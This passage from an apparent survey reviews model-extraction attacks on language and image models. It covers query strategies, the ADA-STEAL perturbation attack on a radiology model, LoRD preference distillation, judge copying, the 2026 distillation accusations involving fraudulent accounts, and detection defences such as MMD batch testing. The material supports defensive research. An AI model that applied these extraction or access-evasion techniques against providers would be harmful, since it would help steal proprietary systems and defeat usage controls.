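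The table gives accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the surrogate. The medical tests cover examination questions (MedQA), questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) and relations between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt). The financial tests cover statements on US monetary policy (FOMC), headlines (HeadLine) and the sentiment of financial phrases (FPB).

| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | ChemProt | FOMC | HeadLine | FPB |
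|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (victim) | 75.5% | 80.1% | 64.9% | 67.1% | 88.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama before training | 49.0% | 55.3% | 24.7% | 41.0% | 78.7% | 65.9% |
| Model Leeching | 58.1% | 74.3% | 44.7% | 48.5% | 80.4% | 66.7% |
| EvoKD | 60.5% | 72.8% | 40.3% | 43.5% | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 62.0% | 74.9% | 43.1% | 54.0% | 83.9% | 68.8% |

The new method did best on five of the six tests and closed between 41% and 79% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4.1. Its lead over the better of the two earlier methods was largest on monetary policy, at 5.5 points. On PubMedQA the lead was only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. With Google's Gemma 2 as the surrogate, the method led on all six tests, by 1.4 to 8.4 points.

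Li and colleagues also report reaching 59.5% on MedQA with 150 queries. In their table, this is higher than the full-budget result for Model Leeching (58.1%) but lower than that for EvoKD (60.5%), although they say it surpassed both earlier methods.

Removing the follow-up questions lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on MedQA and 1.8 on FOMC. Removing the step that seeks out neglected topics lowered it by only 1.2 and 0.6 points. However, failing to cover rare topics would barely affect accuracy on a test made up mainly of common ones.

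### What a general victim and public examinations can test

These results are good evidence that an attacker can overcome a lack of vocabulary when the victim knows the domain and answers in prose, but much weaker evidence about private domains.

Li and colleagues list specialised victims in their description of the experiments, but the only victim in their results table is GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model. Much of its medical knowledge presumably comes from text that an outsider could also find. The surrogate, Llama, was probably pretrained on much of that text too, since it answered almost half of the MedQA questions correctly before the attack. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which evaluates a defence, also uses GPT-4.1 and public tests in medicine, finance and law.

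A general-purpose victim model such as GPT-4.1 has no single domain for the attacker to discover. An open-ended prompt could lead it to cooking as easily as to cardiology. The published procedure starts from terms in the target domain, so the researchers may have chosen the domain themselves. An attacker might find it easier to discover the domain of a hospital's own model, but nobody has tested this.

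Five hundred answers can also hold only a limited amount of new medical knowledge. All three methods raised Llama's score on PubMedQA by 17 to 20 points, although they used different questions or a different order. Part of that gain probably came from practice with this kind of question. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not agreement with GPT-4.1, so their results do not show how closely the surrogates copied its particular behaviour.

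General models are weakest on the knowledge that public tests tend to leave out. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey research on facts that rarely appear in training text. In pretraining, a fact's influence on the weights is proportional to how often it occurs, and updates from more common text can overwrite what the model learned about a rare fact. In one study they cite, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs. They report a similar pattern in law, where models may do well on bar examinations but often invent answers about local statutes and lower-court procedures.

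The way a model generates text can also hide rare knowledge. Many systems discard the least likely next words before choosing one, and the correct word for a rare fact may be among those discarded. An attacker who sees only the finished answer could therefore miss a fact that is reflected in the victim's probabilities.

Success in copying a general victim is weak evidence of whether an attacker could extract rare knowledge from a specialist one, because GPT-4.1 may lack that knowledge and the examinations would barely test for it.

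In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) attacked a specialised medical model, Meditron-7B. They tried to copy it by training another model on 25,000 of its answers to public medical questions. The copy was less similar to Meditron-7B after training (0.42 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words) than before (0.50).

### When further questions stop helping

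*MapSteal*, from October 2026, tests how much an attacker gains by continuing to question the victim. It also uses GPT-4.1 and starts from a few dozen prepared questions in each domain. With every answer, the victim proposes topics for further questions, which may move to a new subject, a new aspect of the same subject, a new circumstance or a new piece of information.

One series starts with the signs and early treatment of appendicitis, then moves on to elderly patients with cognitive impairment and patients allergic to both penicillin and another family of antibiotics. This lets the attacker reach unusual cases without having to think of them. Removing the ability to change the circumstances lowered average accuracy on three medical tests by 1.05 points. The attacker will still miss any unusual case that the victim does not propose.

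The table shows how much a surrogate with 4 billion parameters gained from further questioning, compared with training on only the first few dozen answers. Further questioning brought the total to about 500 answers in each case.

| Domain | First answers | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40 | +1.59 | +0.37 to +2.82 |
| Chemistry | 48 | +0.99 | −0.55 to +2.47 |
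| Cybersecurity | 40 | +0.88 | +0.27 to +1.49 |
| Biology | 42 | +0.35 | not given |
| Business | 64 | −0.20 | −2.31 to +1.89 |
| Computer science | 46 | −0.57 | not given |
| Law | 48 | −2.35 | −3.57 to −1.14 |

The first answers often helped more than all the later ones. In medicine, 40 answers raised the average from 45.2% to 47.3%, and the next 460 or so raised it to 48.9%. In computer science, 46 answers added 5.57 points, but extending the set to 500 lowered accuracy slightly. A few dozen answers cannot teach a model much medicine or computer science, so they probably helped the surrogate use what it had learned in pretraining.

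The decline in law is surprising because the domain has so much public text. The follow-up questions may have led towards the kind of obscure rules that general models often invent answers about, according to Badhe and colleagues. Training on invented rules would make the surrogate worse. *MapSteal* did not check whether the victim's answers were correct, so the cause remains uncertain. The domains also differed in their tests and training settings, and each result comes from a single round of questioning, so the order of the domains in the table may not be reliable.

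More varied questions did not reliably produce better surrogates. On a scale where higher numbers mean each question differs more from earlier ones, the medical questions scored 0.18 and the legal questions 0.26, yet the medical surrogate improved and the legal one got worse. An attacker without a test for the domain would have trouble telling when to stop.

An attacker who had such a test could still misread the results. In a preliminary experiment, a surrogate got 179 suitable medical questions wrong, but answered 129 of them correctly after the researchers reworded them. An attacker who took each wrong answer as a gap in the surrogate's medical knowledge would often have been mistaken.

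### Copying a radiology model with everyday pictures

The closest experiment to stealing a model trained on private data involves images. Shen and colleagues attacked CheXagent, which writes reports on chest X-rays. Its training data include MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 370,000 X-rays with their reports. The attacker had no X-rays and began with CIFAR-100, a public collection of small pictures of everyday things.

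CheXagent wrote a radiology report for any picture it received, but its reports on everyday pictures were short and repetitive, and few mentioned a disease. A surrogate trained on these reports would learn to describe healthy lungs but not the abnormal findings that make a report valuable. The attack, called ADA-STEAL, tries to get more varied reports in three steps.

1. Send 500 everyday pictures to the victim and train the surrogate on the reports that come back.
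2. Ask a public chatbot for examples of normal and abnormal findings on chest X-rays, and combine them into a new target report for each picture. Most of the findings in these reports are abnormal.
3. Change each picture's pixels slightly, in the direction that makes the surrogate more likely to write the target report. Send the changed pictures to the victim and train the surrogate on the victim's reports about them.

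After the attacker changed a picture of a mushroom in this way, the victim's output listed an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. Although these findings are false, the surrogate learns how the victim describes them and which visual patterns trigger the description.

The attacker repeated the steps until it had used 1,500 queries. The table shows the results with IDEFICS, a general image-and-text model, as the surrogate. The score measures how closely the findings in each report, and the relations between them, match those in a radiologist's report. IU X-ray is a second, smaller collection.

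| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent (victim) | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS, unchanged everyday pictures | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS, ADA-STEAL | 15.6 | 19.4 |

The surrogate reached about three-quarters of the victim's score without any medical images. Some of that score may come from learning to write a typical report, since chest X-ray reports share many stock phrases. A second surrogate scored higher, at 18.7 and 25.8, but it was CheXagent with the original weights restored in its language component. An outside attacker would not normally have so much of the victim model to start with.

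Shen and colleagues then varied the starting pictures, using smaller changes to the pixels. Random noise failed, scoring 0.0 on both collections. Everyday pictures scored 14.1 and 22.3, while real X-rays from the victim's own training data scored 7.9 and 10.4. They suggest that the pixel changes spoiled the real X-rays. The comparison did not include unaltered X-rays, so it does not show that everyday pictures are better queries than those.

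In *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, a thesis that includes this work, Zhuang (2025) concludes that attackers can copy such models even under strict limits on what they know. The attacker lacked medical images, but the chatbot could supply what chest X-ray reports contain because that knowledge is public. It could not have described the fault codes in a firm's private tickets.

The attack also does not carry over directly to text. Li and colleagues point out that methods developed for images are hard to use on language models, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a word with a different one. Although the attacker needed no X-rays to train the copy, the researchers needed thousands of them, with radiologists' reports, to evaluate it.

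### What an attacker could save

Specialised models are attractive targets because expert labels are expensive. If a doctor charges $150 an hour and can label 30 notes in that time, each label costs $5 and 10,000 labels cost $50,000. In *MapSteal*, 495 usable medical answers cost about $5.10, or roughly a cent each, so 10,000 would cost about $103. By Shafran and colleagues' break-even rule, an attacker who already had the notes could pay up to $5 per query before hiring the doctor became cheaper.

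Some medical labels don't need an expert. Hospital records already show which patients died or were readmitted within 30 days, so a hospital could train a model on its own records and would gain little from copying another hospital's. Copying saves more on tasks that depend on a specialist's judgement, such as finding the sentence in a radiology report that answers a doctor's question. It may save the most where the victim's output is itself scarce, as with Google's Nepali translations.

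The domains that are hardest to copy may therefore be the most valuable to copy. They are also much harder for some attackers to copy than for others. A rival hospital has its own notes, staff who know the terms, and patients on whom to test the copy. Its notes would differ in style from the victim's, but its queries would closely resemble the notes of its own patients, on whom it would use the copy. Keeping the training notes private protects the owner much less against such a rival than against an outsider with only public text.

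## Copying large general-purpose models

A general-purpose chatbot has no single task dataset for public text to resemble. Its developer pretrained it on much of the public web, including product reviews, encyclopaedia articles and medical textbooks. The open models that an attacker might use as a base for the surrogate were pretrained on the same kinds of text. The victim gets most of what the attacker's base model lacks from post-training, a later stage of its development.

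### Post-training as the private part

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Given ten complaints about headphones and the instruction "Summarise these in two sentences", a model with only pretraining may write an eleventh complaint. Developers first correct this by fine-tuning the model on instructions paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

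The scores often come from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. If R is the reward model's score, the training penalty for each choice is −ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. According to Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, My LoRD*, the developer then trains the language model to maximise

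R(x, y) − β × D_KL(new model ‖ starting model)

averaged over prompts x and the answers y that the model writes to them. The second term limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, and β sets the strength of that limit.

Companies keep most of these instructions, choices and scores private, so nearly every public prompt counts as out-of-distribution for a commercial chatbot. An attacker is unlikely to match the private prompts exactly, so a more realistic aim is to cover the same range of uses, including summaries, debugging, multi-step tasks and requests the victim refuses. An attacker who sends only encyclopaedia questions never sees how the victim fixes faulty code, even if both models were pretrained on plenty of code.

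This account assumes that the two base models are about equally good. If the victim's base model is much better, the surrogate also lacks knowledge that the victim has, which is harder to learn from a limited number of answers. The first attempts to copy ChatGPT had this problem.

### The first copies of ChatGPT

In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied only ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer the reading-comprehension questions in SQuAD. They put each question and its passage into a template that asked for the exact answer and the sentence containing it. About a sixth of the 100,000 requests failed or returned unusable replies. Collecting the remaining 83,335 replies took 48 hours and cost $50.

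The best of six small networks trained on these replies answered 75% of test questions exactly right, compared with 74% for ChatGPT, and gave the same answer as ChatGPT to 73%. The queries matched the test questions perfectly, because both came from SQuAD. But SQuAD already includes human answers, and networks trained on those agreed with ChatGPT nearly as often, with exact-match scores at most 10.5% lower. Most of the agreement therefore came from the networks being good at the task. The attack mainly saved the cost of human labelling, which Birch and colleagues estimated at $3,600.

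In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reported a more ambitious attempt from the same year, which aimed to copy ChatGPT's behaviour in general. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Users had already posted these online, so the researchers did not have to query ChatGPT. The collection included about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels.

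The copies mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a copy did the same 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA and 83% for ChatGPT itself on a second attempt. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, the copies did no better than the original LLaMA, and sometimes worse. One copy explained a machine learning method in ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but got it entirely wrong.

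Gudibande and colleagues also trained copies on data for one task at a time. The table compares these copies with those trained on the broad collection. The question scores are percentages of exactly correct answers, and the summary scores measure word overlap with a human summary.

| Model | ChatGPT data | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
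| LLaMA 7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

The targeted data for factual questions were only 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote to resemble a small starting set. Training on them closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT for the 13-billion-parameter copy. So few examples could hardly have contained many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning as teaching a model to use knowledge it already has, which would explain why targeted queries helped so much.

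Training on the broad data lowered scores on the same questions. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the data's conversational style and the tests. A correct but chatty reply may also lose points on a test that accepts only the exact answer.

For summaries, the targeted queries were passages from online posts, while the test used news articles. Both copies still improved, although only the type of request matched. On the smaller model, the broad conversations worked almost as well, perhaps because users often ask chatbots to shorten or rewrite things.

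A larger base model helped more than additional ChatGPT data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a better base model has a fairly safe advantage, while one that adds private fine-tuning data to a public model is easier to copy. But they used only ordinary fine-tuning, and said that selecting queries carefully or using the victim as a source of rewards might work better.

Researchers have since tried both, starting from much stronger open models. They have collected the victim's written reasoning as well as its final answers. The type of request still mattered, especially for code, in Guha and colleagues' experiments with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

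### The victim's answers as a preference signal

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the surrogate to reproduce the victim's exact words. Liang and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to copy a model that learned from preferences between answers. Their method, LoRD (Locality Reinforced Distillation), builds such preferences over repeated rounds, without human raters or access to the victim's reward model.

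1. The surrogate writes two answers of its own to a prompt that the victim has already answered.
2. As training moves the surrogate towards the victim's answer, the attacker measures how the probability of each of the two answers changes.
3. The answer whose probability rose more becomes the preferred one, and the other becomes the rejected one. If the preferred answer does not pass a minimum standard, the victim's answer takes its place.
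4. The attacker trains the surrogate to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

Suppose the prompt is to translate "Die Ware kam spät an", and the victim answers "The goods arrived late". The surrogate's own attempts are "The goods came late" and "The ware came on late". If a training step towards the victim's answer raises the probability of the first attempt from 2% to 3% and lowers that of the second from 2% to 1.5%, LoRD treats the first as the better answer. This lets the surrogate learn from its own wording without querying the victim again.

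Before a final rescaling, the loss for each prompt is

−ln(P(preferred) / P(rejected)) − clip(ln(P(victim's answer) / P(rejected)))

Here P is the probability the surrogate assigns to an answer. The second term keeps the surrogate close to the victim, and "clip" limits that term's size so that it does not dominate training.

Liang and colleagues claim that LoRD needs far fewer queries than ordinary fine-tuning. With a vocabulary of V tokens, queries of length N and answers of length M, they say that covering the whole space of texts would take on the order of V^N × V^M examples with ordinary fine-tuning, but V^N × C with LoRD, where C is a constant. Both numbers are far too large to be practical, but they show that LoRD reduces only the factor for answers, from V^M to C. The factor for queries, V^N, stays the same, so an attacker who never asks about contract law still learns nothing about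 how the victim handles it.

The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo as the victim and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the surrogate. The scores below are BLEU for translation and accuracy for PIQA and TruthfulQA. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Task | Queries | Victim | Surrogate before | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRD |
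|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| German to English | 16 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| PIQA | 64 | 82.8% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 64 | 41.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% |

Liang and colleagues say the copies were statistically similar to the victim on tasks that need no extra knowledge, such as turning structured data into sentences. In question answering, the copy was within a point of the victim on TruthfulQA but 4.3 points behind on PIQA. In translation, it was 5.6 to 6.9 BLEU points behind. The PIQA and translation gaps are larger than the 3-point maximum that Liang and colleagues state for these tasks.

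Coverage still plausibly explains the difference between kinds of task. A model can turn a restaurant's name, price range and location into a sentence using only the facts in the prompt, so a few examples can cover most of what it has to learn. Sixteen German sentences, by contrast, contain only a tiny part of the language. The jump from 13.0 to about 30 BLEU suggests that Llama had already learned a good deal of German in pretraining and mainly learned from the examples what sort of output to give. The remaining gap is probably due partly to words and constructions that neither the queries nor Llama's pretraining covered well, although the surrogate's smaller size may also contribute.

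A test with the OPT family of open models supports the idea that pretraining affects how well a copy performs. A copy with 30 billion parameters translated Russian into English less well than a copy with 1.3 billion parameters translated German into English. Liang and colleagues conclude that a copy needs some knowledge of the language before it can learn from the victim.

The attacks also copied safety behaviour, which clearly comes from post-training. On one set of prompts, the surrogate's average toxicity score fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 3.55 with LoRD. However, its profanity score rose slightly with LoRD, from 2.80 to 2.84.

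### Copying a judge

Developers often use one language model as a judge of another's answers. Sun, Lin and colleagues copied this ability in an attack described in *JudgeStealer* (August 2026). A judge can score an answer from 1 to 10, choose the better of two answers, or rank several. Sun and colleagues found that strong models are fairly consistent across the three formats. On average, the preferences implied by a model's scores matched its direct choices between two answers 88.7% of the time.

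The attacker therefore asks only for scores. If the victim scores three answers 8, 5 and 3, the attacker can derive three pairwise choices and a complete ranking from those scores. Scoring five answers takes five queries and yields ten pairs. The attacker trains the surrogate first on the scores, then on the pairs and rankings, and finally on all three together so that it does not lose its ability to score.

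The queries came from two public instruction collections, Alpaca and GPT4All, and 25 language models answered them. The table shows how often a surrogate with 1.7 billion parameters agreed with each victim on GPT4All.

| Victim | Exact score | Score within one point | Better of two | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% | 60.3% |
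| Qwen3-235B | 35.3% | 64.0% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 71.7% |

Sun and colleagues advertise a scoring accuracy of up to 73.3%, but they count any score within one point of the victim's as a match. The copy matched that victim's score exactly only 54.0% of the time.

JudgeStealer chooses queries that are varied, that leave the surrogate uncertain, or that may expose a bias such as favouring longer answers. Picking queries at random lowered the surrogate's agreement with GPT-5.4 on GPT4All by only 1.2 points for exact scores and 4.3 points for pairs. Random public instructions evidently covered most of what the test required, as expected when both come from the same collection. The experiment doesn't show how well the surrogate would judge very different material, such as legal drafts.

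The attacker did not need separate queries for each format or knowledge of how the victim had learned to judge. Scores carried over to comparisons and rankings because the victim applied similar standards to all three. Similarly, queries from anywhere were useful with Shafran and colleagues' straight boundary.

Sun and colleagues also tested LoRD, which did badly. With GPT-5.4 as the victim on GPT4All, LoRD's copy gave the exact score 2.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on random queries. LoRD may have too little to compare when the answer is a single number, so its advantage on longer answers might not extend to every ability.

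### The distillation disputes of 2026

Companies now face accusations of copying commercial models on a far larger scale. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic, an American developer, does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies got around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through services that resell access, and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

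| Company | Exchanges | Abilities that Anthropic said it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step tasks |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a surrogate far more to learn from than the answer alone. In others, it asked Claude to grade work against a list of criteria, so that Claude acted as a reward model. Sun and colleagues later copied this kind of grading ability. A company can use such grades to train a model on that model's own answers.

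OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reported.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation against six companies: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

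The advisory lists a broader range of abilities than Anthropic does. For DeepSeek, it lists legal work, creative writing, question answering and multi-step tasks. For the others, it lists software engineering, mathematics and customer service dialogue.

The advisory says DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year, so the original R1 cannot have learned from them, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have.

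Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a wider report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026. That is about nine times the total it reported for all three companies in February.

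These volumes weaken a 2023 conclusion by Gudibande and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could feasibly collect enough ChatGPT data to copy the model broadly. They had used 150 million tokens of it, about a thousandth of what a model sees in pretraining. If the average answer in the Alibaba campaign was 1,000 tokens long, which is only a guess, the answers would total 151 billion tokens, about a thousand times as much as they used.

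#### Replies and missing evidence

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The accused companies do not seem to have replied publicly in detail.

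Outsiders cannot check many of the claims in the dispute. Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It published one approximate example of a prompt, but not the full set of prompts and answers. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

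The number of exchanges shows how much data a company may have collected, but not how much its models improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies could do. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

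### What the targets imply about the queries

If Anthropic's account is right, the companies chose requests that targeted the abilities they wanted in their own models. Nothing in it suggests that they tried to reconstruct Claude's private training data. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability, whereas ordinary customers ask for a much wider mix of things.

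Such concentration helps because it lowers C in the coverage bound. If coding makes up 10% of a general collection of prompts, C is 10 for a company that wants a surrogate for coding. C falls to 1 if every query is a coding request of the kind the company expects from its users. Real answers to coding requests vary too much for a simple count of disagreements, but focusing the queries helps in the same way.

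MiniMax's reported behaviour also suggests that its requests did not depend on the details of one victim's training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax could hardly have designed new queries around the new model's training data in that time.

A company can match its users' requests even more closely, without any public text, by sending those requests directly to the victim. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of the September report, describes some companies feeding conversations between their own models and users to Claude, and silently passing customers' requests to it. The queries would then come from the same distribution on which the company will use its copy.

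The same summary mentions purchases of Claude transcripts from resellers. Other people chose the queries in those transcripts, as ChatGPT's users did for the ShareGPT collection. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks. A buyer who wants to copy a particular ability can pick out the relevant conversations, if enough of Claude's users asked for it.

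A company's choice to target coding and multi-step tasks is weak evidence that focused queries make better copies. These tasks are commercially valuable, and a program can often check whether the result works, so a company might concentrate on them whether or not similarity to the victim's data helps. The controlled comparisons by Gudibande and colleagues and by Guha and colleagues are better evidence, although they involved far fewer queries.

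## Defences that exploit the mismatch

An attacker who queries a model with mismatched public text may get a worse copy and may also be easier to detect. A provider knows what its customers usually send, and encyclopaedia sentences would stand out among the reviews sent to a sentiment classifier. The provider could then block the account, refuse to answer, or return answers that are of little use for training the surrogate.

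Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, used this idea to protect image classifiers. They observed that attackers who lack data like the victim's mostly send out-of-distribution images, and that the victim tends to be less confident about these. When the victim's confidence is low, their defence answers with a second network that they trained to be wrong. This lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. Shafran and colleagues' instrumented victim works in much the same way, although they built it to study attacks rather than to stop them.

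When an attacker's text closely matches the victim's data, the surrogate learns more from each query and the queries look ordinary. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) reports both effects for image classifiers. A detector could recognise a well-known attack because its images were out of distribution, but an attacker with enough unlabelled data from the victim's own distribution was very effective and "virtually undetectable".

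The coverage bound shows why these advantages go together. If the attacker's queries follow the same distribution as customers' inputs, and the attacker wants the copy for the same purpose, C is 1 and u is 0. A detector then also has no difference to find between the two streams of text.

### Classifying single queries

Krishna and colleagues intended their detector of Wikipedia queries as a defence: the API would return a random answer to any query the detector flagged. The table gives the detector's accuracy on three kinds of fake query, though it had seen only the Wikipedia kind in training.

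| Victim's task | Wikipedia queries | Random words | Real inputs with the words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| SQuAD | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The Wikipedia test had equal numbers of real and fake queries, so these figures overstate how useful detection would be in practice. Suppose the MNLI classifier makes mistakes on 0.7% of each kind, and one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker. Out of a million queries, it would catch 993 of the attacker's 1,000 but also flag 6,993 from honest customers, so about seven in eight flags would be false alarms.

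The victim model itself can also be trained to reject nonsensical queries. Krishna and colleagues tested this with SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which a third of the training questions have no answer in the passage. A victim trained on it marked 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries and 97.2% of the random-word queries as unanswerable, so the attacker received few real answers.

| Model | Unanswerable questions (F1) | Answerable questions (F1) | Overall (F1) |
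|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Copy, Wikipedia queries | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| Copy, random words | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the Wikipedia copy scored 16.1 points below its victim, compared with 4.5 points below on the original SQuAD. The random-word copy was almost useless. Answerable and unanswerable questions count about equally in the overall score, so a program that declined every question would score about 50.

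Krishna and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither defence is enough. Honest customers sometimes send unusual text too, and a provider does not want to give them random answers. The classifier therefore suits only tasks for which attackers cannot easily collect real queries, such as answering questions about passages or translating from languages with little text. It was also trained on only one kind of nonsense, and an attacker might produce another kind that it misses. The "unanswerable" label is easy to notice, so an attacker can allow for it when preparing the surrogate's training data.

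### Comparing batches of traffic

A query that looks ordinary alone may be part of an unusual batch. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore test 1,500 queries at a time. Such a window can hold one customer's queries or a mixture from many customers. They convert each query to an embedding and compare the window with past traffic that the provider believes to be honest, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

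MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

Here x_1 to x_m are the embeddings of honest queries, and y_1 to y_n are the embeddings of incoming queries. The kernel k measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at 2σ. Liu, Guo and Dong average four kernels with different values of σ so that the result does not depend on a single value.

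MMD² is the average similarity among honest queries, plus the average similarity among incoming queries, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If these averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, then MMD² = 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the incoming queries were also honest, all three averages would be about 0.6 and MMD² would be about zero.

Mixing attack queries with honest ones weakens the signal quickly. If 10% of the queries in a window come from the attacker, the average similarity within the window is 0.565, and the average similarity between the window and honest traffic is 0.58. MMD² is then 0.6 + 0.565 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.005, a hundredth of its earlier value. In general, if a fraction ρ of the queries come from the attacker, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of attack queries alone, so at 5% it is 400 times smaller.

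The provider sets the threshold without any examples of attacks:

1. Draw two batches of honest queries at random and calculate the MMD² between them. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Take the value that 95% of these results fall below as the threshold.
3. Compare each new window with 20 honest batches of the same size, and raise an alarm if the average MMD² exceeds the threshold.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should give about 5% false alarms, and Liu, Guo and Dong found a rate of 5.3% when they compared each window with a single honest batch. Their full detector had a rate of 0.3% because it averages over 20 batches, which removes much of the random variation.

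Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack queries and ordinary queries. The attacks were those of Krishna and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (MeaeQ), Birch and colleagues (Model Leeching) and Li and colleagues. The ordinary queries were mostly inputs from the victim's own task. The table compares the detector with six others, which Liu, Guo and Dong adapted to use the same windows and the same kind of threshold. The last four columns show how often each method flagged a window, for different shares of attacker queries in the window.

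| Method | What it measures | False alarms | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between the two groups of queries | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the centre of honest traffic | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| DATE | How unusual the wording is | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | Share of very similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
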